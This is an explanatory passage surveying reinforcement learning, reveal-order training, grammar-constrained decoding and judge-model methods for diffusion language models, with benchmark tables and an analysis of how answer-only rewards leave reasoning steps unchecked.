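Here r is the reward, α sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, with α = 0.5, multiplies the probability of each right answer relative to each wrong one by 7.4. In the earlier marble problem example, the model put 60% of its probability on correct solutions, and the target would put 92% there.

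In theory, GRPO's reward and penalty lead to the same target. Zhu and colleagues argue that in practice such methods fixate on a few high-scoring answers. Their method, DMPO, works like this:

1. A recent copy of the model writes several answers to each question, and a script marks them.
2. Each answer gets a weight proportional to e^(r/α), multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The program computes both along the same reveal order.
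3. The program hides random tokens in the finished answers and trains the model to restore them, as in pre-training, with each answer's loss multiplied by its weight.

The path probability matters only in step 2, so the program computes it once per answer instead of after every update. Training stayed stable with up to 24 updates on the same batch of answers. On Countdown, with a fast sampler, DMPO reached d1's level of reward with 31% of the computation.

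Small groups of answers cause a problem because all the weights are positive. If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, step 3 makes those wrong answers more probable. Zhu and colleagues fix this by subtracting a baseline, so that poor answers get negative weights. Without the baseline, a model trained on Sudoku in small batches did not improve.

The next table gives their results with LLaDA and 256-token answers. cGRPO and GDPO are two more reinforcement learning methods for diffusion models.

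| | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 6.1 | 14.5 | 79.8 | 35.0 |
| d1 | 11.0 | 26.6 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| cGRPO | 24.2 | 42.6 | 81.7 | 32.8 |
| wd1 | 22.0 | 49.2 | 80.8 | 37.6 |
| GDPO | 24.2 | 67.2 | 81.2 | 38.0 |
| DMPO | 63.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 38.2 |

These scores can't be used to rank DMPO against d2, because the two studies report different baseline scores. For d1 on Sudoku, for example, one reports 11.0% and the other 22.1%. The starting model also affects the scores. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on worked solutions before applying DMPO, it reached 84.0% on GSM8K but only 25.7% on Sudoku.

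### Training the reveal order

The path probability above includes the probability of the tokens but not of the choice of positions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train both choices in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*. Their method, DCoLT, adds a small network to LLaDA that scores the blanks and draws the next positions to fill according to those scores. The probability of each step is the probability of choosing those positions times the probability of the tokens. The program goes through every denoising step and adds up the updates, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation.

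With 256 steps, DCoLT raised LLaDA's accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K and from 38.9% to 44.6% on MATH. On programming problems, it raised the pass rate from 39.6% to 59.1% on HumanEval and from 40.2% to 51.6% on MBPP. In a separate test with 64 steps, training only the small network raised LLaDA's GSM8K accuracy from 47.3% to 69.2%. Training LLaDA as well raised it to 81.1%.

### What a reward for the answer leaves unchecked

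The first solution to Ben's problem includes the invalid step "Giving marbles away leaves half of them", but it ends in the right answer and would earn the full reward. It therefore gains exactly as much in DMPO's target as a valid solution does.

Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions are valid, 10% reach the right answer by invalid steps and 60% are wrong. If the reward removes all the wrong answers and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, valid solutions make up 75% of the total and right but invalid ones make up 25%. Accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, but the share of right answers that rest on invalid steps stays at 25%.

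Real training should do somewhat better than this, because a network learns from thousands of problems at once. Halving the marbles works only when the numbers fit, so over many problems subtraction earns more reward. This helps only with steps that affect the answer. If a diffusion model fixes its answer before filling in the working, the working can't change the reward for that attempt. When the answer is rewarded, training raises the probability of the working too, whether or not it is valid.

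The evaluations of d2, DMPO and DCoLT count right answers and working programs, so it's unclear whether these methods make valid reasoning steps more common. Ruan and colleagues added a reward for answers the model can restore, but it doesn't check the steps either. Researchers have trained autoregressive models with rewards for individual steps, but that requires a reliable way to judge each step.

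### What the model had already learned from text

A large gain from reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model could already reason, as DMPO's formula illustrates. Suppose a model gives correct solutions to some kind of problem a total probability of one in a thousand. With α = 0.1, the target multiplies the probability of each correct solution by about 22,000 relative to each wrong one, which puts 96% of its probability on correct solutions. A model that learned this target would score very well on these problems, although the distribution it had learned from text almost never produced a right answer.

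A high score after training on problems the model has not seen shows that the network can represent a way of getting them right. To find out what the original distribution favoured, one has to look at the scores before training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LLaDA solved 80% of GSM8K problems beforehand and DMPO added less than 3 points. It solved 6% of Sudokus beforehand and DMPO added 58. On GSM8K, then, the text-trained model already favoured right answers, and on Sudoku it clearly did not. (Reinforcement learning can also take a model outside the conditions of Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors, so a low error rate afterwards doesn't contradict the bound.)

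DCoLT's test with LLaDA unchanged comes closest to showing hidden ability, because a better reveal order let the same denoiser solve another 22% of the problems. But the network that chose the order had learned from graded answers, so the combined system had a new distribution. The baseline was also unusually weak. It filled 256 tokens in 64 steps, several at a time, and the same denoiser scored 78.3% with 256 steps. Much of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding the errors of filling tokens in parallel.

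### Decoding under a grammar

Training changes probabilities but doesn't rule anything out, whereas constrained decoding rejects any token that would break a formal rule. The rules usually come from a context-free grammar, which describes how to build legal texts from smaller legal parts. The syntax of C++ or JSON can be described this way.

For an autoregressive model, the program only has to check whether the text so far has a legal continuation. A partly filled diffusion text has gaps in the middle. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, handle the gaps like this:

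1. When the model proposes a token, describe the set of all texts that contain the visible fragments in the right order, with anything at all in the gaps. For `int __() { __ 2;}` this set includes `int main() {return 2;}`.
2. Work out whether this set shares any text with the set that the grammar allows.
3. If it does, accept the token. If not, reject it and ask the model for another.

After 100 rejections, the program stops using the model and fills the gaps with arbitrary legal text. The table shows LLaDA's results with 32 steps, as percentages. SMILES is a notation for molecules. An answer counts as correct if the generated code passes its tests or the output matches the reference.

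| | Legal, unconstrained | Legal, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 13.3 | 99.7 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| JSON | 77.6 | 100.0 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| SMILES | 58.2 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The constraint almost always makes answers follow the grammar but hardly affects whether they are correct. Every SMILES answer followed the notation's grammar, but only 1% matched the reference molecule. The constraint adds a median of 0.1 seconds per answer and at most 7.8 seconds.

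The check in step 2 lets a gap hold any number of tokens, but a masked diffusion model has a fixed number of blanks, so the check can accept text that the model cannot finish. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C program that contains `for (`, one blank and then a closing bracket. A `for` statement needs two semicolons between its brackets, which usually take two tokens, so the program can no longer be finished. Mündler and colleagues' check would still accept the closing bracket.

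Their alternative, LAVE, checks each token the model proposes. It uses the denoiser's predictions for the other blanks to draw ten ways of filling the gaps before the last visible token, then runs an ordinary parser on each. It accepts the token if at least one version can continue legally, so an accepted text always has a legal continuation. But it can reject good tokens, because the ten draws may not include a legal filling even when one exists. In a test on texts that could be completed, this happened about 2–3% of the time.

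On C++ with LLaDA, 74.2% of programs were legal without constraints, 86.1% with Mündler and colleagues' method and 90.9% with LAVE. The shares that passed their tests were 16.3%, 17.8% and 19.5%, respectively. The unconstrained figures are far higher than in the table above, probably in large part because this study used four times as many steps. LAVE's guarantee also doesn't account for the length limit, so a long Java program can still end before its last bracket.

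A grammar guarantees that text is well formed, but not that it is true. "Giving marbles away leaves half of them" is a grammatical English sentence, and a grammar for simple sums would accept both "18 − 9 = 8" and "18 − 9 = 9".

### Puzzle rules as a reward

The rules of Sudoku define a correct answer, so a program can check the whole solution. *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules to train DDReasoner, which is not a language model. DDReasoner represents a puzzle as a grid of numbers, adds Gaussian noise to the unknown cells and learns to remove it. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 if the finished grid is correct and 0 if any cell is wrong. Later rounds drop the puzzles that the model has solved and give more attempts to the harder ones.

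This reward corrects a weakness of the denoising loss, which barely changes when one cell out of 81 is wrong. The researchers also continued the ordinary training on more puzzles, to separate the effect of the reward from that of extra training. The table gives the percentage of unseen puzzles solved completely.

| | First stage only | More ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
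| Sudoku, about 34 clues | 78.2 | 82.8 | 97.8 |
| Sudoku, 17 clues | 8.0 | 9.5 | 18.3 |
| Mazes, 10×10 | 71.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| Mazes, 20×20 | 43.3 | 58.4 | 100.0 |

The reward produced gains that more data could not. But on Sudokus with 17 clues, the fewest that allow a unique solution, the trained model solved 99.0% of the training puzzles and 18.3% of new ones. It had received nearly all the available reward without learning a method that generalizes to new puzzles.

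The model is small (5.3 million parameters for mazes) and solves a whole test set in seconds. During solving, the program enforces only the rule that the given cells stay fixed. Everything else depends on what the network learned, so even a score of 100% on 2,000 test mazes doesn't guarantee that it will solve the next one. Checking each finished grid would ensure that the program returned only valid grids, but with a single attempt per puzzle it would return nothing for about 82% of the 17-clue puzzles.

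### A second model as judge

Most reasoning has no complete set of rules that a program can check. *Diffuse Thinking* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as the judge instead. A diffusion model proposes several candidates for the next step of a solution, and the autoregressive 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 picks the most promising. The models repeat this until they reach an answer. The diffusion model can write many short proposals quickly, and the judge mostly reads, which is much faster for an autoregressive model than writing.

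The table compares different proposers with the same judge. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved, then the number of problems processed per minute. The Game of 24 is like Countdown with a target of 24, and a solution counts only if every intermediate calculation is also right. In trip planning, the task is to find a route through three cities that fits the available flights.

| Proposer | Game of 24 | Trip planning | GPQA |
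|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (autoregressive) | 12 / 0.30 | 4 / 0.23 | 32 / 0.13 |
| DeepSeek 7B (autoregressive) | 12 / 0.36 | 11 / 0.25 | 33 / 0.38 |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 12 / 0.48 | 16 / 0.35 | 33 / 0.56 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 13 / 0.45 | 29 / 0.40 | 37 / 0.46 |

The diffusion models were faster proposers and at least as accurate, and Dream was much more accurate on trip planning. The proposers performed about equally well on the Game of 24, the only column that measures valid steps. The system is still slow, taking about two minutes per Game of 24 problem.

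A judge can only choose among the steps it receives. When Shao and colleagues tested single steps of the Game of 24, LLaDA had a correct one among five proposals only 16.5% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving at about eight proposals. Fine-tuning the diffusion model on single steps raised the full system from 13% to 21% on the Game of 24. (The paper's text assigns these figures to the science questions of ARC-Challenge, which contradicts its main results.)

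The judge makes valid steps more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because its judgments are also predictions by a model trained on text. If the proposer and the judge have learned the same common mistake, the judge may well favor it. A few lines of code could check every arithmetic step in the Game of 24 without error. No such program exists for GPQA, where the best pair answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.
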